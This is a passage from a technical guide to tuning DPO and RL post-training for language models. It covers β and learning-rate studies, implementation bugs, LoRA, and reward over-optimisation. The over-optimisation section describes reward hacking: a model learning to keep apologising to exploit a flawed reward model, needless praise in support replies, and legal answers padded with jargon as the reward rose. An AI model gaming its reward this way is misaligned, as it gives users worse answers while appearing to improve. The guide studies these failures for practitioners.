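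*OLMo* (2024) reports β = 0.1 for the Allen Institute's first model of that name. *Olmo 3* reports β = 5, but it averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, so the fiftyfold increase is largely a change of unit. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes both conventions and uses β = 5 with averaging. *GAW-PO* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 10 for SimPO, a variant that averages.

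The summed and length-normalized forms of DPO are easy to confuse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized" and trains with a version that divides by length, but the original objective sums log-probabilities without dividing. The paper uses β = 5 for seven open models and β = 0.5 for an eighth, so β can differ tenfold even among recipes that normalize by length.

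If a team copies β = 5 into code that sums log-probabilities over tokens, the optimal Δ for a pair preferred 75% of the time is only 0.22, and the model hardly changes. If the team instead uses β = 0.1 in code that averages them, the optimal Δ is 11 per token, or 2,200 over a 200-token response. In practice, β then no longer limits how far the model moves, and only the learning rate and the length of the run do.

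No single factor converts per-token β to per-response β for a whole dataset, because responses differ in length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) therefore treats the two as separate quantities. When log-probabilities are summed, a gain of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens but only 0.4 over 20 tokens, so the gradient from long pairs shrinks much sooner. Averaging over tokens avoids that difference. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, of summed DPO, SimPO and averaged DPO, only averaged DPO beat the starting model overall.

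### What 142 training runs found

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran a large controlled test of learning rate and β in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the same SFT, then ran DPO with the summed loss and AdamW on about 259,000 pairs from Olmo 3's preference data.

Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They tried extra settings on some models, up to 18 in total at 4 billion parameters. Repeating the nine settings on UltraFeedback and on three Llama models brought the total to 142 runs. They tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks, which use LLM judges, and seven tests with fixed answers.

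At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst. The gap between two models' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and a 295-point gap corresponds to an 84.5% chance. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, which corresponds to a 73.3% chance of winning, but the worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the best setting produced the 176-point gain, the worst is about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it roughly two times in three.

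These were plausible settings, with learning rates from 4×10⁻⁷ to 8×10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. A team that chose badly within those ranges could spend its whole DPO budget and wrongly conclude that its preference data was useless.

The best setting depended on both the model's size and the kind of test. Learning rates in this table are in millionths:

| Parameters | Best for chat | Best for fixed-answer tests |
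|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 |
| 14 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 |

The best learning rate for chat was much lower for larger models. At 8 billion parameters, the best rate for fixed-answer tests was ten times the best rate for chat, so a team has to decide which matters more before choosing a rate. Many of the best settings were at the edge of the grid, including all those with β = 0.01, so better ones may lie outside it.

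Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss, measured on held-out pairs, is simple, but Mahadik and colleagues found that it worked poorly. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. The average regret was 0.62 on chat and 0.50 on fixed-answer tests. At 0.6 billion parameters, this method picked the worst setting for chat.

Losses at different values of β aren't comparable, but ranking the learning rates separately within each β didn't fix the failure. The rank correlation with overall quality (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five model sizes. The share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly tracked quality very closely for the two smallest models, but its correlations for the other three were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

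A likely reason is that validation loss measures how the model scores stored responses, most of which it would never write, while users see the responses it does write. Two runs can score the stored pairs similarly and still write quite different responses.

Of the nine shared settings, the same one was best for both the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 1.7-billion one. On the 4-billion model, that setting gave a regret of 0.997, almost the worst possible, but on the 8-billion model it gave only 0.287. A setting that worked for one model therefore did not always carry over to a model of similar size. The nine settings also tended to rank in opposite orders on Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size, with correlations of −0.67 at about 4 billion parameters and −0.40 at about 8 billion.

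Changing the preference data did as much damage, even with the model and its SFT held fixed:

| Parameters | Best on Olmo 3's data | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Olmo 3 setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of the UltraFeedback setting on Olmo 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
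| 8 billion | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best setting for one dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. Run length may explain part of this. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, which gave 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 for the other dataset, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to move the model as far. That wouldn't explain why UltraFeedback also favoured a higher β.

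The four chat benchmarks ranked the settings in broadly similar orders, with average correlations from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. The fixed-answer tests barely agreed with one another (−0.10 to 0.27), partly because they measure different abilities. Replacing the LLM judge, a Qwen model, with Google's Gemma 4 barely changed how the settings ranked on the combined chat score for four of the five models (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). For the fifth, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, so a model this small is a poor stand-in for choosing a larger model's settings.

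Results from a single benchmark can still be misleading. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, AlpacaEval ranked the settings differently from the other three chat benchmarks. Average agreement among the benchmarks was 0.92 without AlpacaEval and 0.32 with it.

For a team with a small budget, the most useful result is that trial runs can often be stopped early. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 with the final ranking, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4-billion model, the leading setting at that point was also the eventual winner. With Llama, the leader at 20% was the eventual winner for two models and came close for the third.

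Earlier checkpoints were less reliable. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the correlation on chat was 0.08 at about 20% of training but 0.72 at 30%. A short trial is good evidence for dropping the weakest settings but poor evidence for choosing between the two best.

The study trained each setting only once, so some of the 295-point gap may be luck, especially because the gap compares the best of many runs with the worst. Geng and colleagues trained their best setting with five random seeds and kept the best run, following Tülu 3's developers, who had found that results can depend on the seed. Keeping the best run makes the published score higher than a typical run would get.

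Mahadik and colleagues also used only two preference datasets, ran most of their tests on one model family, and tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Their results give much stronger evidence that settings can fail to transfer than they give about how often this happens.

### Studies in which the settings mattered less

When Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to recognise questions with the same meaning, accuracy stayed between 89.69% and 89.75% as β went from 0.1 to 0.5, and changing the learning rate had almost as little effect.

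*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports intermediate sensitivity for an 8-billion-parameter legal model. Its accuracy was 70.1% at β = 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05, 73.7% at 0.1 and 72.9% at 0.2. Lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. Each figure comes from one run, but a later version of the model varied by only about 0.6 points between seeds, so the 3.6-point range across β values is probably real, while the difference between β = 0.1 and 0.2 could easily be chance.

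The kind of task explains part of the contrast with the grid study. Feng and Yang's model chooses between two labels, and accuracy depends only on which one is more likely, so pushing the right label further ahead changes the loss but not the answer. SFT alone had also done about as well, which left little to gain. In open-ended chat, a model that drifts too far can become wordy, repetitive or odd, and a judge comparing responses can notice any of these.

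How sensitive the results appear also depends on the measure. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at several values of β and got similar training curves and validation results. But on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, only β = 0.01 did relatively well, and some of the other values scored below the SFT model.

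These studies also searched less widely, usually changing one setting at a time. The GPT-2 sweeps varied the learning rate with β fixed, then varied β with the learning rate fixed. That can miss the bad combination of a high learning rate and a low β, which lets the model drift furthest.

### Variants meant to reduce tuning

Several methods change the loss so that the settings matter less. β-DPO adjusts β during training according to the quality and difficulty of the data. SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Its loss is

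loss = −log σ(β × m − γ)

Here m is the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's, and γ (gamma) is the margin by which the chosen response has to beat the rejected one. Training without a reference model takes about 20% less time than DPO, but the team has two settings to choose instead of one.

Later methods adapt the margin or the strength of the KL penalty to each pair. RMiPO, which Liao and colleagues propose, sets γ according to how much more each response depends on the prompt, so that unclear pairs keep a large margin and continue to influence training. SimPER bases its loss on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text, and has no such settings at all. Liao and colleagues tuned the competing methods and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, using win rates adjusted for length:

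| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| β-DPO | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 38.1% | 49.1% |

The gains over DPO look large, although β-DPO did worse than DPO on Mistral. On MT-Bench, the same Llama models all scored between 8.0 and 8.3, compared with 8.1 before preference training, so the ranking depends heavily on one benchmark.

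Other studies disagree about SimPO. Khorasani and colleagues measured win rates of 15.30% for SimPO and 16.39% for DPO with Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval. Their own method, which scales each pair by an estimate of how uncertain its prompt is, reached 21.62% but requires training five auxiliary models first.

Most of these variants also keep β, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that RMiPO works only if β is in a reasonable range. Some variants add more settings, which can matter as much as the ones they were meant to control. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for noisy labels, adds six. As these were varied one at a time, its win rate against DPO ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. Every value beat DPO, but the comparison used one fixed DPO baseline, and the grid study suggests that a better-tuned baseline could narrow the gap.

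For most teams, plain DPO with a proper search over learning rate and β is the safer place to start. SimPER is the most tempting alternative because its loss has no hyperparameters to tune, but teams still have to choose a learning rate.

### The KL coefficient in online RL

In online RL, β multiplies only the KL penalty, so lowering it leaves the reward term unchanged. This makes the effects of β and the learning rate easier to separate than in DPO. But β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. If a new reward model's scores are five times as far apart, β has to be five times as large to keep the same balance. A team that retrains its reward model can therefore weaken the penalty relative to the reward without changing β.

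A β value from DPO doesn't automatically carry over as the KL coefficient for training with a reward model. Kruzhilov's derivation makes DPO's β equal to the KL coefficient divided by the noise in annotators' choices. The standard formula sets that noise to 1. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss uses the same scale unless someone rescales its scores, adds a length penalty or combines it with another reward.

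GRPO standardises advantages, which cancels the scale of the reward, so DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 is little guide to the right β for PPO with raw rewards. The right β also depends on whether the KL divergence is summed or averaged over tokens, because 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token response.

One practical advantage of online RL is that the team can estimate the KL divergence at every step from the model's fresh responses. It can choose a KL range based on earlier runs that people liked, and raise β if the KL goes above that range early in a run. This gives much more control than copying a fixed β from another project.

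### A search that a small team can afford

The following procedure is for DPO and is based mostly on the grid study. Its starting values are suggestions, because no published setting is a safe default.

1. Find out whether the training code sums or averages log-probabilities. With sums and full training of all weights, start with learning rates of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 millionths and β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. With averages, Geng and colleagues' ranges are a better start, with β at 5 or 10 and learning rates from 0.05 to 0.5 millionths. Adapters may need higher rates, as the legal model's 20 millionths suggests.
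2. Before training, choose a few hundred prompts from the product's own traffic and decide how to compare responses to them. Add a few fixed-answer tests to catch lost abilities. Don't rank the runs by validation loss.
3. Start all nine combinations and pause each at 30%. The learning-rate schedule should be the one for the full run, because the early results in the grid study come from checkpoints of full runs. A short run that brings the learning rate down to zero by its end is a different experiment.
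4. Compare the nine partial models with the SFT model, and check how far each has drifted from it. A model that hasn't moved probably needs a higher learning rate. Train the best three to the end.
5. If the winner is at the edge of the grid, try the next value beyond it.
6. Train the top two again with a different random seed. If the order changes, the difference between them is too small to matter, and the team can pick the one that drifted less.

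Steps 3 and 4 take as much computing as 4.8 full runs (9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7) instead of 9, and the repeats bring the total to 6.8. In the grid study, a run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 8 hours of H100 time on UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs and about 99 hours on the 259,000 longer pairs. The search would take roughly 54 GPU-hours on UltraFeedback, plus evaluations. Across the study's UltraFeedback runs, evaluation took nearly as much computing as training.

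A team that can do only four or five runs could fix β and vary the learning rate. *Olmo 3* describes a similar search, which fixed β at 5 and varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, because more optimisation improved quality only up to a point that differed between tasks. Automatic search methods, which use earlier results to choose the next setting, need more computing. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, these methods modestly outperformed random search with about sixteen full runs' worth of computing, but showed no detectable advantage with two.

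The search over learning rate and β has to be repeated when the model or the preference data changes substantially. A comparison of two datasets or two training methods also needs equal tuning for each, since extra tuning for one can decide the result. Geng and colleagues therefore tried the same number of settings for each dataset.

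## Implementation errors that pass for bad settings

An implementation error makes the code compute a different loss from the one the team means to minimise. A poor setting is a badly chosen value, such as too high a learning rate, in code that computes the right loss. People confuse the two because both can leave a model that barely changes, drifts too far or writes odd text. Teams usually respond to these symptoms by searching again over learning rate and β.

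A search over settings can hide an implementation error without removing it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes such an error in TRL, a widely used training library. One variant of GRPO produces a single loss value per response instead of one per token. Under some of the library's loss options, a later step copies that value to every token, which multiplies each response's advantage by the response's token count. A 400-token reply then counts 20 times as much as a 20-token reply with the same advantage. Changing one option fixes the error. Lowering the learning rate instead shrinks both updates and may keep the run stable, but the long reply still counts 20 times as much.

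Tuning β also can't fix code that averages log-probabilities when the team meant to sum them, because the two differ by a factor of the response's length. To check for this, a team can add up the token log-probabilities of one short and one long response by hand and compare the totals with the trainer's figures.

### Templates and masks

A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. SFT, preference training and the live product all need the same template. If the product uses a different one, the model receives a format it never trained on, and its weaker replies look like the result of too little training. Verma gives the example of an agent that writes its tool calls in a format the serving software can't read, so every call fails despite a good training run. To check for a mismatch, developers can run one conversation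 through both the training code and the serving software and compare the tokens.

A mask marks which tokens count towards the loss, normally only those the model should learn to write. The Qwen3.5 template lacks the markers TRL uses to find the assistant's tokens. According to Verma, asking TRL to train only on those tokens either stops the run with an error or silently produces a mask of all zeros, so the model learns nothing.

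If DPO sums log-probabilities over an empty mask, both responses would have a log-probability of zero, so Δ would stay at 0 and the loss at 0.693. This looks like too low a learning rate, but raising the rate would not change the loss.

A mask can also include tokens it shouldn't. Including the prompt's tokens has little effect on summed DPO, because both responses follow the same prompt and its log-probability cancels in Δ. With averaging, it usually doesn't cancel, because the two responses differ in length. In agent training, different actions lead to different tool results, so including those results in the mask trains the model to predict what a tool will return. Verma recommends printing one example with its mask and checking that the mask covers only the assistant's tokens.

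### End markers, padding and truncation

A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-text token, so training has to handle that token correctly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, listed more than 20 implementation details while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts.

One such error concerns padding, the filler tokens that make all responses in a batch the same length. Many teams reuse the end marker as padding. The code then masks the real end marker along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop during SFT, and its summaries often run on. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final model always ended its summaries.

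Code can also read the reward from the wrong position. The reward model's score is valid only at the end marker. In one example, the scores at the last three tokens were −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only the 0.65 was the reward. Code that reads one position too early gets 0.24, which looks like an ordinary score.

Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO at every model size, without searching for better values. A GPT judge preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Even with correct code, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model drifted very far from the SFT model, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

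Nie and colleagues found a version of the stopping problem in Meta's chat characters, which sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. They used token counts to find the prompts that triggered loops, masked the end-of-turn token in the DPO and online DPO losses, and added a penalty for long responses in online RL. Loops in live traffic fell by 57.8% with all three changes combined.

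Masking the end marker caused endless replies in one project and helped to fix them in another, probably because SFT only raises the marker's probability, while DPO also lowers it in rejected responses. If the model gives the marker a 90% probability at the end of a rejected reply, cutting that to 9% adds 2.3 to Δ and lowers the loss, but the model may become less likely to stop elsewhere too. Nie and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, so this is an inference from the formula. Masking the marker in DPO works only if SFT has already taught the model to stop.

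Truncation can cause the same fault. If the code cuts every response at a maximum length, a longer chosen response can lose its end marker while the rejected response keeps its own. The pair then trains the model against stopping, with no end marker in the chosen response to offset the effect. Counting how many chosen and how many rejected responses lack an end marker reveals the problem before training starts.

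In online RL, a response that reaches the token limit has no valid reward. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a score of −1, which also encourages the model to finish within the limit. In its reasoning and coding stages, *Rufus-Air* instead left truncated responses out of the loss. That avoids penalizing good answers for being long, but a smaller share of each batch contributes to training as truncation rises. Its developers tracked that share and raised the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens during the coding stage.

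### Faults that come from the data

Correct code can also train a model on a bad signal. When Meta's characters answered Hindi speakers in English, the main suspected cause was the reward model's preference for English, which checking the loss would not have revealed. New data cut those failures from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set, and also cut unrequested translations into English from 64.4% to 1.1%.

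Overused phrases such as "OMG" also came largely from the model's training text. Nie and colleagues wrote a program to clean the SFT data and the RL prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Reading live replies is the best way to find such faults.

### Differences between the trained model and its reference

At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are normally identical, so Δ should be 0 for every pair. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes Δ nonzero. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off because it makes log-probabilities impossible to reproduce. In PPO, it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the probability ratios away from 1 before the model has changed.

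In DPO, the average loss is a poor way to detect noise in Δ. At β = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average loss only from 0.693 to about 0.694, and a standard deviation of 5 raises it only to about 0.72. The noise is immediately visible in the individual values of Δ.

Stored reference log-probabilities are another source of error, because they are valid only if computed with the same template, truncation and numerical precision as the training run. Small rounding differences are harmless, but a Δ of several units before training starts is a problem.

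When training with an adapter, a team can obtain the reference model by switching the adapter off. But if the adapter also contains the SFT changes, this gives the model from before SFT, and the penalty pulls the model being trained back towards its behaviour before SFT. Lowering β would weaken the pull, but the penalty would still measure drift from the wrong model.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

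Online RL usually runs two programs, a fast sampler that generates the responses and a trainer that computes the updates. GRPO and PPO assume that both programs give each token the same probability, but the probabilities often differ.

Rounding is one cause of the mismatch between training and inference. Most teams train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but coarse steps. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, an older format with a narrower range. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

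One test of the effect used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. With BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 in both programs, training accuracy reached about 99%. The mismatch grew before the runs collapsed, which makes it a useful early warning.

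FP16 doesn't always matter this much. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model in *Relax* (2026), FP16 cut the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016, and rewards turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards were nearly the same. *Rufus-Air* sampled mostly in 8-bit precision during two stages while training in BF16. A team whose mismatch stays small and steady has little reason to switch to FP16.

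The other main cause is old weights. Some systems keep sampling from an earlier version of the model while the trainer updates it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compared the two causes by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for 40 steps. With a sampler that matched the trainer, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. The paper also tested two corrections with an 8-bit sampler and with one that never received new weights. Importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, and score centering subtracts the average update expected under the sampler.

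| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding error stays roughly constant, but errors from old weights compound, because each biased update widens the gap that biases the next one. A correction that works for one cause can therefore fail for the other. The stale sampler here is an extreme case of the second problem, and the obvious remedy is to send it new weights more often.

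The sampler and trainer can also use different tokens for the same text. A sampler may generate "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he", while a trainer that receives only the text encodes it as one. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, deliberately split about one token in 25. This changed a single update 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of data would have. In ordinary samples, however, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of tokens, and the effect on final accuracy was unclear.

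Passing the sampled token IDs directly to the trainer, as *Rufus-Air* does, removes the problem. It also prevents a worse one, in which other software repairs a malformed tool call and the trainer treats the repaired text as the model's output.

Most of these experiments used rewards for checkable answers. The same faults can occur with a reward model, because the two programs work the same way whatever supplies the reward.

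### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual kind of adapter. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r sets the size of A and B, and α is a fixed scale. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, in SFT on small and medium datasets. LoRA also matched it in RL on mathematics, even at rank 1.

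One explanation is that a reward carries very little information. If each response provides about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each would provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. Preference pairs also provide about one bit each, so the argument should extend to DPO, but the experiments didn't test that.

LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning in other comparisons. After DPO, Feng and Yang's GPT-2 model reached 88.48% with LoRA and 90.05% with full fine-tuning, again in single runs. Research cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, after 10 to 20 runs with different seeds and proper selection on held-out data. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason, LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score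 on a mathematics contest with 34% of the GPU memory. For most product teams, the memory saved is worth the lower score, but a full fine-tuning run is worth trying if a point or two of accuracy matters.

Many poor LoRA results come from settings. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a rate copied from a full fine-tuning recipe will usually be too low. Adapters on the attention layers alone also did worse than adapters on all layers. But a poor result can also come from an implementation error, such as forgetting to load the adapter or merge it into the served model. Users then get the old model, and an A/B test shows no difference however well the training went.

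### Tests to run before a full training run

These tests take much less computing than a search over settings, so they should come first.

1. Print five training examples as tokens, with their masks. Compare the prompt tokens with those the serving software produces for the same conversations, and check that each response ends with the right marker.
2. Count the empty masks, the truncated responses and the missing end markers, separately for chosen and rejected responses.
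3. Run one DPO step and look at Δ for every pair. It should be 0, apart from rounding, and the loss should be 0.693. In PPO, the probability ratios should start at 1.
4. Train on 50 pairs until the loss is close to zero, raising the learning rate if necessary. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.05 needs a Δ of about 30. If the loss won't fall, the mask may be empty or the weights frozen.
5. Read the responses that this small model writes. The 50-pair test also passes if someone has swapped the chosen and rejected columns, and a reader will often notice that the replies have moved the wrong way.
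6. For online RL, have the trainer score the sampler's tokens before any update, and compare the log-probabilities. The gaps in *Relax*, 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, give a rough sense of scale. Keep tracking the gap during the run, and if it grows, try Qi and colleagues' test on problems the model can already sometimes solve.
7. Load the small model into the real serving software and send it a few ordinary requests. Its replies should match those from the training code closely, stop on their own and produce tool calls that work.

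## Over-optimisation: when the reward rises and quality falls

Even with correct code and sensible settings, training can make a model worse, because the reward is only an estimate of quality. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the measured reward while real quality falls. It is easy to miss because teams usually track the reward during training.

### How it differs from overfitting and reward hacking

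If a reward model ranks 95% of its training pairs correctly but only 60% of held-out pairs from the same batch, it has overfitted, meaning it has learned details specific to the training pairs. Over-optimisation can happen even when the reward model does equally well on both sets, because training the language model changes the responses that the reward model scores.

Reward hacking, in its narrower sense, means finding a specific exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model learned to keep apologising, and the run collapsed.

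Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" to mean the same thing, but the difference matters when a team has to fix a model. A team that spots a specific exploit, such as unnecessary apologies, can collect preference pairs that mark it as worse. Over-optimisation can be harder to fix this way because it may come from dozens of small faults, none of them obvious in a single reply. A model can also exploit the reward without over-optimising. If a support assistant opens every reply with needless praise but its answers have improved a lot, overall quality is still rising.

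### Why the reward stops tracking quality

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the mechanism with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model writes a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model scores the bad answer highest. Suppose its scores are 1 for the good answer, 0 for the mediocre one and 2 for the bad one. The formula for the best model, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), then gives these results:

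| | Share of bad answers | Average reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| β = 1 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.5 | 21% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.25 | 69% | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.1 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Light training helps because good answers replace mediocre ones, but stronger training makes the rare bad answer common. The reward model would still do very well on a test set drawn from the starting model, ranking 92% of pairs of different answers correctly, because the bad answer hardly ever appears there.

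Real reward models fail in a similar way once training pushes the language model towards text unlike their comparison data.

Some reward model errors do less damage than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that if the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, quality would keep rising with the reward, but more slowly than the reward suggests. If the noise had as much variance as true quality, half of any gain in reward would be a real gain in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Quality falls when the errors favour particular kinds of response and training can produce more of those responses.

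### The scaling laws of 2022

Measuring the rise and fall takes so many labels that collecting them from people would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against those models and scored the results with the gold model.

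They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n, which trains nothing: the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest reward is kept as the answer. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true reward then followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gains the most at d = 2, a KL of 4. By d = 4, a KL of 16, the whole gain has gone. In the best-of-n formula, quality always returns to its starting level at four times the KL of the peak. In the RL formula, it does so at e², or about 7.4, times that KL.

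Both formulas are fits to data with no theory behind them. Gao and colleagues chose the first using values of n up to 1,000, but it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak gold-model score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. These results come from GPT-3-era models and a gold model built much like the reward models it was used to evaluate, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

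### DPO and newer reward models

DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell.

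Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The final checkpoint of a DPO run may therefore be worse than an earlier one, and saving four or five checkpoints during training requires only extra storage. A ranking of settings at 30% of training can match the final ranking even when every model has already passed its peak quality.

The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest was the most resistant. Among the methods, IPO, a variant of DPO, was the most resistant. Its loss is lowest when βΔ equals 1 and rises beyond that, which removes the incentive to keep pushing the two responses in a pair apart. Gao's RL formula fitted the DPO results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the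 exact formula.

More data raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated Gao's set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about 25%.

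In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL budget, which limits how far a language model should move, should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many labels would therefore justify only about 4.6 more units of KL. Flipping about a third of the labels at random, more often on close pairs, did not change the pattern. They chose among stored responses and did not train a language model, so a real RL run may behave differently.

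A reward model that scores higher on a test set may not provide a better training signal. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring beat those that don't on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a language model trains against them.

Quality can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become about 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

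### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

The clearest published case of over-optimisation in a live product is version 12 of Meta's chat characters. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's for the same conversation. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons.

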